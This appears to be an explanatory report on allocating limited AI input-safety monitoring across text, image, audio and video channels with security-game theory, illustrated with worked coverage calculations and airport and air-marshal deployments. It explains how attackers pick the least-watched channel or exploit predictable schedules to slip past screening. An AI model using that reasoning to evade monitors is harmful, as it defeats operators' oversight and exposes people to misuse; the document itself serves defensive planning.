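# Dividing Limited Safety Monitoring Among Input Channels When the Attacker Chooses the Channel

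## The problem: several input channels, limited checking, and an attacker who picks

Many AI systems accept images, audio and video as well as typed text. Each kind of input is a channel that an attacker, a person or group seeking harmful help from the system, can choose to use. The system's operator (the defender) checks inputs for misuse, but must divide a limited capacity for checking among the channels. Game theorists call problems like this security games and have studied them for about two decades, mostly for airport police and coast guards.

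Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which takes text, images, audio and video files. A developer who builds a public service on such a model needs to screen its inputs. OpenAI offers a free screening tool, *omni-moderation*, but its product page marks audio and video as "Not supported". OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories of harm. The tool checks text for all thirteen but images for only six, and the document gives performance figures only for text. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes wider protection for the company's own products, with in-house classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time.

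Research also concentrates on text. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare their test collection with eight earlier safety benchmarks, all of which contain text, while three contain images, two contain audio and two contain video. In *OmniGuard*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) called the existing screens for video and audio "overly simplified". The gap is closing, though. Of the nine screening models in *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), two handle only text and three handle every channel.

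Text probably dominates the traffic as well, although the public figures are a poor guide. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put multimedia at 7.8 percent of ChatGPT messages and described it as the fastest-growing use. That figure counts messages about making, analysing or finding media, so it includes typed requests for a picture and may well leave out a photographed homework problem.

### Scores, thresholds and rare events

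A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely an input is to be harmful. The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every input that scores above it. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a check catches when the operator applies it. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the check flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Axelsson (1999) pointed out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a detector that flags everything has perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 100 percent.

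A good classifier can therefore still do badly if its threshold is in the wrong place. In *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned study of a commercial text-screening tool, the tool's risk scores perfectly separated harmful from harmless synthetic English messages about gambling harm, yet it recommended no action on 14.4 percent of the harmful ones. A threshold also doesn't carry over from one body of traffic to another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1 percent of one pool of harmless text prompts flagged between 2.0 and 3.6 percent of a second pool, also of text. An operator with four channels should expect to set at least four thresholds and to revisit them as the traffic changes.

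The larger difficulty is that misuse is rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The classifier catches 90 of the harmful inputs but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Perfect recall would hardly change that (100 correct flags out of 10,099), whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make about one flag in twelve correct.

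Axelsson first worked this out for intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins in computer logs. He assumed a small installation with a million log records a day, of which 20 came from intruders. Even with perfect recall, the false-alarm rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be genuine. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2 percent were genuine, and Axelsson believed, but did not measure, that a security officer would by then have learned to ignore the alarm.

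Measured error rates for current tools support the same conclusion. In Tuzhykov's English tests, recall ranged from 84.9 to 94.1 percent across six categories of harm, and the false-alarm rate from zero to 4.3 percent. If 1 percent of messages were harmful, a hundred times the rate in the example above, about 18 percent of the flags for social engineering would be correct, and about 35 percent of those for bullying. These shares might be higher in real traffic, since Tuzhykov wrote most of the harmless test messages to resemble harmful ones. Such low shares are easy to miss in research papers because test sets usually contain a high proportion of harmful cases. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid measures that depend on how common misuse is in the test set, and report recall at a fixed ceiling on false alarms.

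Human reviewers can fix some of this. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read a flagged case alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may pick up a signal but miss intent or nuance. For example, a novelist might ask the same question as someone planning a poisoning. The reviewers may ban the account, escalate the case or dismiss it, and users can appeal, which adds to the reviewers' work.

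### Three scarce resources

Checking uses up computing power, tolerance for false alarms, and reviewers' hours.

Channels differ greatly in how much computing power they need. *Rocks, Pebbles and Sand* (2026) measured the load that requests put on models that accept several kinds of input. An image request typically took 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the small units into which a model breaks its input, and a video request often took 10,000 to 100,000 or more. These figures are for answering requests rather than screening them, but a classifier that examines a whole video must process much the same frames. Operators can save computing power by running a light check on every input and a heavier one only on the doubtful cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade of this type with two thresholds, in which the share of inputs that fall between them determines how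 much extra computing power is needed.

Tolerance for false alarms is the share of harmless requests that an operator can accept having blocked, delayed or sent to review. Pramod and colleagues set a fixed limit of 10 percent and ask how much recall a monitor can achieve within it. On a service with a million inputs a day, that limit would permit about 100,000 false alarms a day, though the comparison is loose because they count whole conversations with an AI agent rather than single inputs.

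Review capacity is the number of flagged cases that people can read in a given time, and it depends on how many hours reviewers work. If each of the 10,089 daily flags in the example took three minutes to read, finding the 90 harmful requests among them by reading them all would take about 500 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

An operator can buy more computing power almost immediately. Adding reviewers' hours takes longer, because the operator has to find and train people and give them controlled access to private conversations. Spending more does not make users more tolerant of having harmless requests refused. It can only get more recall out of the same tolerance, through a better classifier or through reviewers who clear mistaken flags before they affect the user.

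### Harm that reacts and harm that does not

An obvious way to divide these resources is to give the most to the channels with the most traffic or the most past incidents. Whether that works depends on the source of the harm.

Take a service that recorded 100 harmful inputs last year: 90 in text, 6 in images, 3 in audio and 1 in video. Coverage is the probability that an attack through a given channel meets a check at all. Suppose that the operator can afford 100 percentage points of coverage in total, at the same price on every channel, and divides them in proportion to the incidents: 90 percent for text, 6 for images, 3 for audio and 1 for video. If the harm is accidental, as when a user in good faith asks for something dangerous, next year's cases will fall roughly where last year's did, and checks will reach about 81 in 100 of them. (Spending everything on text would reach 90, so strict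 proportion is only a rule of thumb, but past frequency is the right thing to look at.)

An attacker who knows the division sends the request as video, where it has a one in a hundred chance of being checked. If the operator had spread coverage evenly, at 25 percent per channel, checks would have reached only 25 of the 100 accidental cases, but no channel would have given the attacker a better chance of avoiding a check than any other. Dividing coverage by traffic instead of by past incidents fails in the same way wherever most of the traffic is text. An attacker's move from a guarded target to a less guarded one is called displacement, and operators cannot predict from past incidents where it will lead.

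The example favors the attacker by assuming that they know the coverage figures and can get as much out of the system through video as through text. If video works less well than text for the attacker's purpose, an even split wastes checks on it, and the best division lies somewhere between the two.

### The security game

A security game is a way to decide how to divide the monitoring among channels. The defender first commits to a mixed strategy, which means checking channels at random with a fixed probability for each. The attacker observes these probabilities and chooses the channel with the highest expected payoff, which is called the attacker's best response. The payoff depends on the risk of a check and on the attacker's value, meaning what a successful attack on that channel is worth to the attacker. The defender anticipates the best response and sets the probabilities to minimize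 the damage it does. Any game in which one side commits and the other observes and responds is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) traces the practical use of these games to police patrols at Los Angeles airport in 2007, where there were too few officers to watch every terminal at once. Airport safety experts supplied the game's values. The researchers deliberately made the pessimistic assumption that the attacker knows the odds of meeting a patrol at each terminal, though not where the patrols will be on a given day.

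In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose applying the method to AI oversight at three stages. In training, the attacker corrupts the human feedback a model learns from, and the defender decides which pieces of feedback to audit. In evaluation, the defender assigns a limited number of human or automated reviewers to fields such as coding, medicine and law. Coding errors may be more frequent, but medical errors can do far more harm. In deployment, the defender decides which of several models handles each task, expecting problems where weaker models are used. They do not cover dividing checks among input channels, but that problem closely resembles the evaluation and deployment cases.

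Kim and colleagues offer a proposal without experiments, and they acknowledge several obstacles. The payoffs are hard to estimate because the damage done by corrupted feedback has to be inferred from noisy data, evaluators need values that reflect rare disasters rather than average error, and in deployment the risks of each model are often unknown at the start and change quickly. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no common framework yet describes them as resources in one game. Tasks combine into larger tasks, so it is unclear what counts as a target, and the range of tasks is open-ended. Data on real attackers are scarce. A plan for a live service would also have to run in real time, over many rounds. The theory assumes a very strong adversary, and Kim and colleagues want to know what it can guarantee against a weaker one.

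In both evaluation and deployment, they let the adversary stand for either a real attacker or nature, meaning failures whose location nobody chooses. This deserves more caution than they give it. In the arithmetic above, a defender who plans for a reacting opponent but faces accidental harm reaches only 25 in 100 cases, when following the record would have reached 81. Treating nature as an enemy is a defensible precaution when nobody knows where failures will occur, but when somebody does know, it can mean missing most of the cases that knowledge would have helped to find.

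Applied to input channels, the standard game rests on six assumptions:

- The defender knows what a successful attack through each channel is worth, to the attacker and in harm done. Airport experts could tie such values to the number of passengers in a terminal, and there is no equally plain measure for a harmful answer from an AI system.
- The attacker observes the coverage and responds rationally. Operators do not publish their checking rates, and some attackers may simply use whatever comes to hand.
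- There is one attack. A user of an AI system can try again within seconds.
- Getting caught costs the attacker something. A refused request may cost nothing, and a banned user may be able to open another account.
- The targets are separate, so that an attack falls on one channel and a check there has no effect elsewhere. A single request can combine text with an image or a recording.
- The list of targets is closed. Terminals do not appear overnight, whereas developers add new kinds of input and attackers find new uses for the old ones.

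## The basic model: how to divide coverage so that no channel stands out

Under these six assumptions, an operator can calculate the best division of coverage exactly, and the arithmetic is short for four channels. In this example, a small service has one specialist team, which can watch one channel per shift. A successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker through images, 8 through text, 6 through audio and 4 through video, and the operator loses the same amount. These values are invented, and only the ratios between them affect the coverage. The example also assumes that the team catches every attack on the channel it is watching, although no real check catches every attack.

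### Payoffs and the order of play

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gave the game a form that later researchers adopted. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the target is guarded when attacked and one for each if it is not. In the paper's example, an attack on a guarded target is worth 5 to the defender and −10 to the attacker, while an attack on an unguarded target is worth −20 to the defender and 30 to the attacker. If the defender guards the target with probability c, the attacker's expected payoff is −10c + 30(1 − c), or 30 − 40c, which is negative when coverage exceeds 75 percent.

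In the simpler running example, the attacker gets the channel's value, v, from a successful attack and nothing from a failed one, so the expected gain is v(1 − c). The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, which makes the game zero-sum.

A division of coverage gives each channel a probability, between 0 and 1, of being monitored, and these probabilities can add up to at most the number of teams. Several channels may tie for the attacker's highest expected gain, and Kiekintveld and colleagues call these the attack set.

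The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits to its best coverage and the attacker then chooses the best target given that coverage. In this equilibrium, an attacker who finds several targets equally good chooses the one best for the defender.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the tie-breaking rule, which favors the defender, is there only to make the best solution well defined. The best coverage usually produces ties, but the defender can generally adjust it slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers the target the defender would choose. In a zero-sum game the rule makes no difference, because targets that tie for the attacker also tie for the defender.

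### Lowering the highest gain

Suppose the team spends half its shifts on images and half on text. The attacker's expected gain is then 5 on images, 4 on text, 6 on audio and 4 on video, so the attacker chooses audio. Text has more coverage than necessary, so the operator can do better by moving some of it to audio. Shifting 10 percentage points raises the gain on text to 4.8 and lowers the gain on audio to 5.4, which is the most the attacker can then get.

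A similar move is available whenever a covered channel offers less than the highest gain. The improvements run out only when every covered channel offers the attacker the same gain and every uncovered channel offers that much or less. Call this common gain k. On a covered channel v(1 − c) = k, so the coverage must be

c = 1 − k/v.

If the operator has m teams and covers n channels, the coverage on those channels must add up to m. Adding up the right-hand sides and solving for k gives

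k = (n − m) ÷ (the sum of 1/v over the covered channels).

For images, text and audio with one team, k is 2 ÷ (1/10 + 1/8 + 1/6), or 5.11. The coverage is 0.489 for images, 0.362 for text and 0.149 for audio. Video gets no coverage, because even an attack that is sure to succeed there is worth 4, which is less than k.

The formula works only for the right set of channels. Applied to all four, it gives a k of 4.68 and coverage of about −17 percent on video, which indicates that video does not belong in the set. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) derives formulas for any number of assets and defensive resources in a related game. Those formulas also require conditions on the rewards and costs to keep the probabilities feasible.

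The table compares the best division with four cruder ones. Each cell shows the coverage, followed by the attacker's expected gain. The traffic shares, like the values, are fictional.

| Division of one team's time | Image | Text | Audio | Video | Attacker's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized gains | 48.9% (5.11) | 36.2% (5.11) | 14.9% (5.11) | 0% (4.00) | 5.11 |
| In proportion to value | 35.7% (6.43) | 28.6% (5.71) | 21.4% (4.71) | 14.3% (3.43) | 6.43 |
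| Equal coverage | 25% (7.50) | 25% (6.00) | 25% (4.50) | 25% (3.00) | 7.50 |
| Images only | 100% (0) | 0% (8.00) | 0% (6.00) | 0% (4.00) | 8.00 |
| In proportion to traffic | 15% (8.50) | 80% (1.60) | 4% (5.76) | 1% (3.96) | 8.50 |

Dividing coverage by traffic does worse than ignoring three channels. Equal coverage worked best in the earlier example of the service with 100 recorded incidents, but only because the attacker there could gain as much from any channel. Dividing coverage in proportion to value comes closest to the best division, but it still gives too little to images and uses 14 percent of the team's time on a channel the attacker would not have chosen even if it were unmonitored.

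To carry out the best division, the operator could put 47 tickets in a drum, 23 for images, 17 for text and 7 for audio, and draw one before each shift, putting it back afterwards. A fixed rota with the same proportions would be much weaker, because an attacker who worked it out could wait for a shift when nobody was watching images and collect the full 10.

### Why the operator's own losses drop out

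Korzhyk and colleagues give a more general formula, for games in which the defender's losses need not match the attacker's gains and a failed attack may carry a penalty. The coverage of a target is

c = (U − k) ÷ (U − C),

where U is what the attacker gets from an unguarded attack there and C is what the attacker gets from a guarded one. Targets where U is below k get no coverage. The formula holds if there is one attack, each team can guard any single target, and a guard always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this coverage is the only best one, barring the special case in which a guarded attack on some target is worth exactly k.

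Only the attacker's payoffs appear in the formula. Suppose the operator lost 20 instead of 10 from a successful image attack, while the attacker still valued it at 10. The best coverage would stay the same. Watching images more would mean watching text or audio less. The attacker would then have better odds there, and the operator would lose more than before.

Under the tie-breaking rule, the attacker chooses text or audio, and the operator's expected loss is 5.11. However, an image attack would be equally attractive to the attacker and would raise that loss to 10.21. The operator can avoid relying on the rule by moving one percentage point of coverage from audio to images. The attacker's expected gain is then 5.17 from audio and 5.01 from images, so the attacker chooses audio.

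But that margin is thin. If the attacker valued images at 10.5, an image attack would be worth 5.26 to them, and the operator would face the more damaging attack. An operator who cares much more about one channel than the attacker does should probably leave a wider margin than the theory requires, because it assumes the operator knows the attacker's values exactly.

The formula also gives the effect of penalties. If each failed attempt carried a penalty of 2, such as the loss of an account, the best coverage would be 45.9 percent for images, 35.1 for text and 18.9 for audio. The attacker's expected gain would fall from 5.11 to 4.49 without any extra checking.

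### ORIGAMI, step by step

An operator with four channels can find the right set to cover by trial and error. Kiekintveld and colleagues devised a procedure called ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference) that finds it in one pass, starting with the most valuable target. With one team it runs as follows:

1. Rank the channels by value. With no coverage anywhere, the attacker chooses images and gets 10.
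2. Cover images until they offer only 8, as much as text does. This takes 20 percentage points of coverage and leaves 80.
3. Cover images and text together until both offer 6, as much as audio does. Images now have 40 percent coverage and text 25 percent, which leaves 35 points.
4. Work out what it would take to bring all three down to 4, the value of video. It would take another 78.3 points. Only 35 are left, so video stays out.
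5. Share the 35 points among images, text and audio so that their gains fall together. Images get 8.9 points, text 11.2 and audio 14.9, and the common gain falls from 6 to 5.11.

Audio gets the most coverage in the last step because it is a less valuable channel, so each percentage point of coverage reduces the attacker's gain there by less. Audio therefore needs more points to reduce that gain by the same amount as on the other channels.

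The procedure also stops if some target reaches full coverage. This can happen when an attack on a guarded target still benefits the attacker, for example if a system answers part of a request before the check finishes. If images were worth 7 to the attacker even under constant watch, adding more teams could not reduce the attacker's expected gain below 7.

With two teams, the operator can reach step 4. Lowering the attacker's gain on the first three channels to 4 takes 143 points, and the other 57 go to all four channels. Coverage is then 68.8 percent for images, 61.0 for text, 48.1 for audio and 22.1 for video, and the attacker gets 3.12. The first team cuts the attacker's gain by 4.89, but the second cuts it by only 1.99, because each further reduction requires extra coverage on more channels. A third team would cut it by 1.56.

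Two teams must also coordinate, since there is no point in both watching the same channel. The operator can coordinate them by drawing one of 77 tickets at random, each listing a pair of channels: 23 for images and text, 30 for images and audio, 7 for text and audio, and 17 for text and video. The share of tickets that list a channel equals its required coverage. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that such a mix always exists when the teams are interchangeable and each can guard any target.

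This result makes large games manageable, because the operator can find the coverage first and work out the assignments later. For example, pairing each of the four channels with each of OpenAI's thirteen harm categories would give 52 separate targets. Five teams could cover them in about 2.6 million ways, but the coverage consists of only 52 numbers.

ORIGAMI applies only when a guard helps the defender and hurts the attacker at every target. For games without that restriction, Kiekintveld and colleagues wrote ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of Security Resources). It is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, in this case yes-or-no variables that record which target the attacker chooses. The program maximizes the defender's payoff, subject to the condition that the chosen target is one of the attacker's best options under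 that coverage.

Kiekintveld and colleagues tested both methods on random games. With 20 targets and five guards, the fastest earlier general method averaged 4.68 minutes, while ERASER took 0.002 seconds. With 3,000 targets and 25 guards, ERASER took about 13 minutes and ORIGAMI took seconds. In a single trial with a million targets and 10,000 guards, ORIGAMI finished in about an hour and a half on 2009 hardware.

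### When the attacker cannot see the coverage

An attacker may have to choose a channel without knowing the coverage. Game theorists treat this as a game with simultaneous moves and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only their own.

In many games, the outcome depends heavily on whether one side can commit first. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which a leader chooses between moves a and b and a follower chooses between c and d. Whatever the follower does, the leader earns 1 more from a than from b. If both move at once, the leader therefore chooses a, the follower chooses c, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to tossing a coin between a and b, the follower does better by choosing d, and the leader averages 3.5. This works only if the follower knows about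 the commitment and believes it.

A coverage plan that relied on such an effect would be risky for an operator whose checking rates are secret. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the basic security game avoids this problem. If the attacker strikes one target, and each team can guard any subset of its assigned targets, then the best coverage to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the operator can use the same coverage whether or not the attacker has watched the system. This is the most useful theoretical result for AI monitoring, since operators can rarely tell how much an attacker knows.

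In the Nash equilibrium of the running example, an attacker who could not see the coverage would use audio 43 percent of the time, text 32 percent and images 26 percent. At those rates, an hour of the team's time prevents the same expected loss on all three channels, so the operator has no reason to shift time between them. The attacker has to use audio most often because stopping an attack there saves the operator only 6, compared with 8 for text and 10 for images.

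Even a complete record of attacks would be a poor guide to dividing coverage against an attacker who adapts. If an operator divided coverage in proportion to the attempts on each channel, images would have only 26 percent coverage, and an attacker who noticed could expect to gain 7.45 there.

The equivalence has two limits. One is that it can fail when teams must guard a fixed bundle of targets. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a single guard protects either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker cares only about the first pair. The defender would much rather face an attack on target 1 than on target 2. If the guard spent more than half the time on the first pair, the attacker would prefer target 2, so a defender whose commitment the attacker can see covers that pair only half the time. If the attacker cannot see the commitment, limiting coverage does not influence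 the attacker's choice, so the guard should protect the first pair all the time.

The other limit is more relevant to AI systems, where one user can try several channels in an afternoon. Korzhyk and colleagues show that when an attacker can strike several targets at once, the best coverage can depend on whether the attacker sees it. In one of their examples, the defender loses 11 if a particular target is attacked while unguarded and 10 if it is attacked while guarded. A guard there prevents little damage but can deter an attacker who sees it. With two attacks, the best coverage for that target is therefore two thirds if the attacker can see the coverage and zero if not. In their simulations, the two solutions differed extremely rarely with a single attack but fairly often with several.

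### Several kinds of attacker

The model so far assumes one attacker whose values the operator knows, but real attackers want different things. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore include several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability of appearing. The operator chooses one division of coverage for all of them, and each type makes its own best response. A game in which one side is uncertain of the other's type is called a Bayesian game.

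Suppose that four in five attackers value the channels as before, while the rest can use only video and do damage worth 12 if they succeed. The best coverage is now 40 percent for images, 25 for text, 35 for video and none for audio, which loses all its coverage because of the attackers who can use only video.

The best division also depends heavily on the size of that minority. If video-only attackers made up less than about 17.5 percent of the total, the operator should leave video unmonitored, but just above that share, video should get 35 percent of the coverage. The expected loss changes far less. When one attacker in five is video-only, the loss is 6.36 with the new division and 6.49 with the old one, so an operator who misjudged the mix slightly would have a very different schedule but not a much worse result.

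Computing the best coverage is harder for several attacker types than for one. The older approach merged all the types into a single attacker whose every move specified a channel for each type. With four channels and ten types, that attacker would have more than a million moves. Paruchuri and colleagues proved that a single mixed-integer program can keep the types separate and still find the same optimum. The patrol-scheduling system at Los Angeles airport used their method, DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver). The problem is still NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

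### Leaving a target open on purpose

Economists and political scientists studied much the same problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, modeled a defender who is unsure what the attacker wants, and found that the defender should sometimes leave a location undefended. Bier (2005), in an earlier report with the same title, explained that this can be right even if an attack there is certain to succeed. Leaving a location undefended is more likely to be right when the budget is tight and the targets differ widely in value.

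In their model, the defender doesn't randomize but spends money on each location to make a successful attack less likely, which is closer to buying a better classifier than to sending a team to a different channel each shift. The defender's own losses also matter in a way they don't in the basic security game. Because the defender can't be sure which target the attacker prefers, it generally spends more on a location when that location becomes more valuable to the defender. This seems closer to the position of an AI operator, who usually has some idea how much harm a successful attack would do but can only guess how attackers value each channel.

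Bier used the result to criticize how the United States distributed counterterrorism grants. Congress had guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the money, so about 40 percent of the total was distributed regardless of risk. An operator might similarly guarantee every channel some minimum coverage. In the running example, a 10 percent minimum would raise the attacker's gain from 5.11 to 5.36. That increase may be acceptable because the minimum limits the harm if the operator has underestimated a channel's value to the attacker. If video turned out to be worth 7 to the attacker, the gain there would be 6.3 with the minimum and 7 without it.

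Bier also found that a defender can protect one location too heavily. Attackers then turn to other locations, where they may do more damage, and the defender can be better off weakening the strong one, even if doing so saves nothing. This cannot happen in the running example, because there the attacker's best option is always the operator's worst outcome. It could happen if a very good image check drove attackers to audio, and successful audio attacks were worth slightly less to them but did far more harm.

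In the same model, the defender prefers to make its defenses public, because it cannot steer attackers with defenses they do not know about. This result should not be read as advice to publish checking rates.

The model leaves out attackers who enjoy beating the best-protected system, and it assumes that nobody learns what the defender values most by looking at the defenses.

Attackers may also give up or go to another AI system, which a modeler can represent as an extra dummy target (Xu, 2016, *The Mysteries of Security Games*). Suppose the attacker in the running example could get help worth 5.5 elsewhere. Covering 45 percent of images, 31 percent of text and 8 percent of audio would lower the attacker's expected payoff on every channel to about 5.5. This would take about 85 percent of one team's time, and the team could use the rest to cover every channel slightly more, which would make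 going elsewhere strictly more attractive.

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, worked out the defender's best allocation for separate sites and then for three harder settings. In the first, the defender can also spend on measures that protect every site at once, such as border defense or intelligence. An AI operator has similar options, such as checking accounts or training the model to refuse harmful requests, which come out of the same budget as monitoring the channels. In the second, the defender faces both strategic and nonstrategic threats, such as bioterrorism and natural disease, much as an AI operator faces both deliberate misuse and accidental harm. In the third, the defender is uncertain which targets the attacker prefers.

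Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, compared this problem with Blotto games, in which two sides divide their forces among several fronts at the same time. Many Blotto games have only very complicated randomized solutions, but there is always a very simple solution when the defender allocates first and the attacker then chooses where to strike.

### What makes the computation hard

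The basic game is easy to solve because any team can guard any one target. Real teams are more restricted. Air marshals, for example, have to fly routes that end where they started. Kiekintveld and colleagues extended ERASER to handle guards with different abilities and fixed bundles of targets. In their example, one guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3. No schedule can give targets 1 and 3 half the coverage each and leave target 2 with none. With more complicated bundles, their program can return coverage figures that no schedule could achieve.

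*Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) reviews known results on when security games become hard to solve. Fast exact methods exist if the guards are interchangeable and each covers at most two targets at a time, or if the guards differ but each covers only one. In all other cases the problem is NP-hard, even when the game is zero-sum. Xu showed that the difficulty depends essentially on which combinations of targets the defender can cover together, and hardly at all on the payoffs or the choice between a Stackelberg and a Nash equilibrium.

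Input monitoring can easily fall on the hard side of this line. A single classifier may screen images, audio and video together, while a reviewer who speaks a given language can help with text and audio but not images. The closest match to screening inputs to an AI system is probably the screening of airport passengers, in which machines work at different speeds and passengers fall into different risk groups. Perrault and colleagues describe it as the largest and hardest kind of security game. With only four channels, a computer can try every assignment. The difficulty matters in practice once an operator also divides the channels by language, type of customer and category of harm.

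## Security games in use at airports, ports and parks

The computer scientist Milind Tambe and his colleagues turned the theory into five working systems. Three of the systems scheduled guards to protect against terrorism at Los Angeles airport, on airliners and in ports. The other two were used against fare evasion on Los Angeles trains and poaching in wildlife parks, which happen often enough for researchers to count. The designers or their research center wrote most of the evaluations.

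### Checkpoints and dog teams at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) in August 2007. The software scheduled vehicle checkpoints on the inbound roads and assigned bomb-sniffing dog teams to the eight terminals each hour. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai et al., 2010) reports that the police had previously rotated checkpoints in a cycle with some random changes. Under that system, no checkpoint was in the same place two days in a row, so anyone who saw one knew that road would be clear the next day.

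Security experts gave the designers confidential formulas for calculating payoffs from passenger loads, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity an attack would bring. They also used intelligence reports to estimate the attackers' payoffs. The model allowed for several types of attacker, such as a well-financed group and an amateur.

ARMOR was in use for about ten years. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (Maya, 2019) dates the original software to 2008–2013 and a paid upgrade, AVATA, to 2014–2017. A fact sheet from CREATE (2025), a homeland-security research center at the University of Southern California, still listed the airport police as users, along with the air marshals and the Coast Guard. The police had probably stopped by 2025, though, because Maya, who worked at the same center, gives more specific dates.

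### What the ARMOR evaluation measured

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest evaluation of ARMOR. In the game model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a higher expected payoff than six teams sent to terminals uniformly at random. Jain and colleagues report the scores for four versions of the airport's game. Six uniformly scheduled teams averaged −1.47, while three, five and six teams on ARMOR's schedule averaged 1.11, 3.38 and 4.41.

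The theory nearly guarantees a result like this when targets differ in value. In the running example with four input channels, one team can hold the attacker to an expected gain of 5.11. An operator who spread coverage evenly would need 1.96 teams to do the same. Uniform random coverage is also a weak baseline, since simply covering channels in proportion to their value would require only about 1.4 teams.

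Jain and colleagues also compared the game's schedule with imitations of the old checkpoint schedules. They simulated an attacker who watched a single checkpoint move among five roads for up to 100 days and looked for patterns. Over 100 trials, the game's schedule did better on average than both a fixed cycle and a random schedule that never used the same road two days running.

Taylor and colleagues then varied the model's assumptions:

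- They changed the mix of two attacker types, with one, two and three checkpoints. ARMOR's schedule beat the uniform one at nearly every mix. The two tied where the only attacker type present preferred not to attack at all.
- They multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two.
- They dropped the tie-breaking rule that favors the defender. Attackers who broke ties at random, or in the way worst for the police, made little difference.

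The second test offers limited reassurance because, in the basic game, the best coverage depends only on the attacker's payoffs, which are the ones the experts had to guess. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can produce arbitrary changes in the best schedule. They also cite laboratory games in which ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform ones against paid volunteers.

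The evidence from the airport itself is thinner. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR-scheduled checkpoints turned up firearms. One vehicle held 22 guns, some loaded, and three others held a loaded pistol or rifle. All four stops apparently led to arrests, five in total. The other three stops, which found a loaded handgun, two unloaded shotguns and an unloaded pistol, led to none. Taylor and colleagues call the list encouraging but not conclusive, and suggest that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate. The list does not connect any of the stops with a planned attack, and recall cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many weapons passed the checkpoints undetected.

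Jain and colleagues found that drug offenses detected at the checkpoints rose from 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR to 30 in 2008, but they caution that the number of checkpoints had not stayed constant. According to Taylor and colleagues, the police had run one checkpoint a day before ARMOR, and afterwards a larger security budget paid for several. More checkpoints would have found more drugs under almost any schedule.

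Expert opinion of ARMOR was favorable. The director of the airport police said it "makes travelers safer", an assistant chief told Congress it had helped make the airport safer, and a team of Israeli transport-security specialists judged it a key part of the airport's defenses. The police could override its schedules but chose not to. That suggests they trusted it, although people also leave a default alone when they cannot tell whether it is wrong.

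None of these measures captures deterrence, which may be the main benefit of a patrol. Measuring it would require knowing how many attacks the schedule deterred. Comparing results with ARMOR switched on and off might have helped, but Taylor and colleagues considered this impractical at best and unethical at worst. They would also count it as a success if ARMOR led an attacker to strike somewhere other than the airport. An operator responsible for every channel of an AI system can't count it as a success when an attacker moves from images to audio.

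Kiekintveld and Tambe, two of the four evaluators, had helped build ARMOR, and the Department of Homeland Security paid for the work through CREATE. The evaluators acknowledged the gaps and proposed further tests, including mock attacks by security staff and a study of costs. But the airport treated its wider arrest statistics as sensitive, so an outsider could hardly have checked the results.

### Air marshals and Coast Guard boats

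The Federal Air Marshal Service started a limited pilot of IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling) in October 2009 to assign armed marshals to international flights. Officials scored general attributes of flights, and the software combined the scores into payoffs, because experts could not reasonably value every flight individually. In a test with 2,571 flights, this took 114 entries instead of 10,284 (four payoffs for each flight), and the number does not grow as flights are added.

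Jain and colleagues tested IRIS on a week of real flights with invented payoffs. In the largest region, assigning marshals uniformly at random achieved 81 percent of the payoff from IRIS's schedule. The Federal Air Marshal Service ran its own evaluation and concluded that IRIS met its requirements, but disclosed no details. Perrault and colleagues describe an evaluation by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) as independent, but the marshals are part of the TSA.

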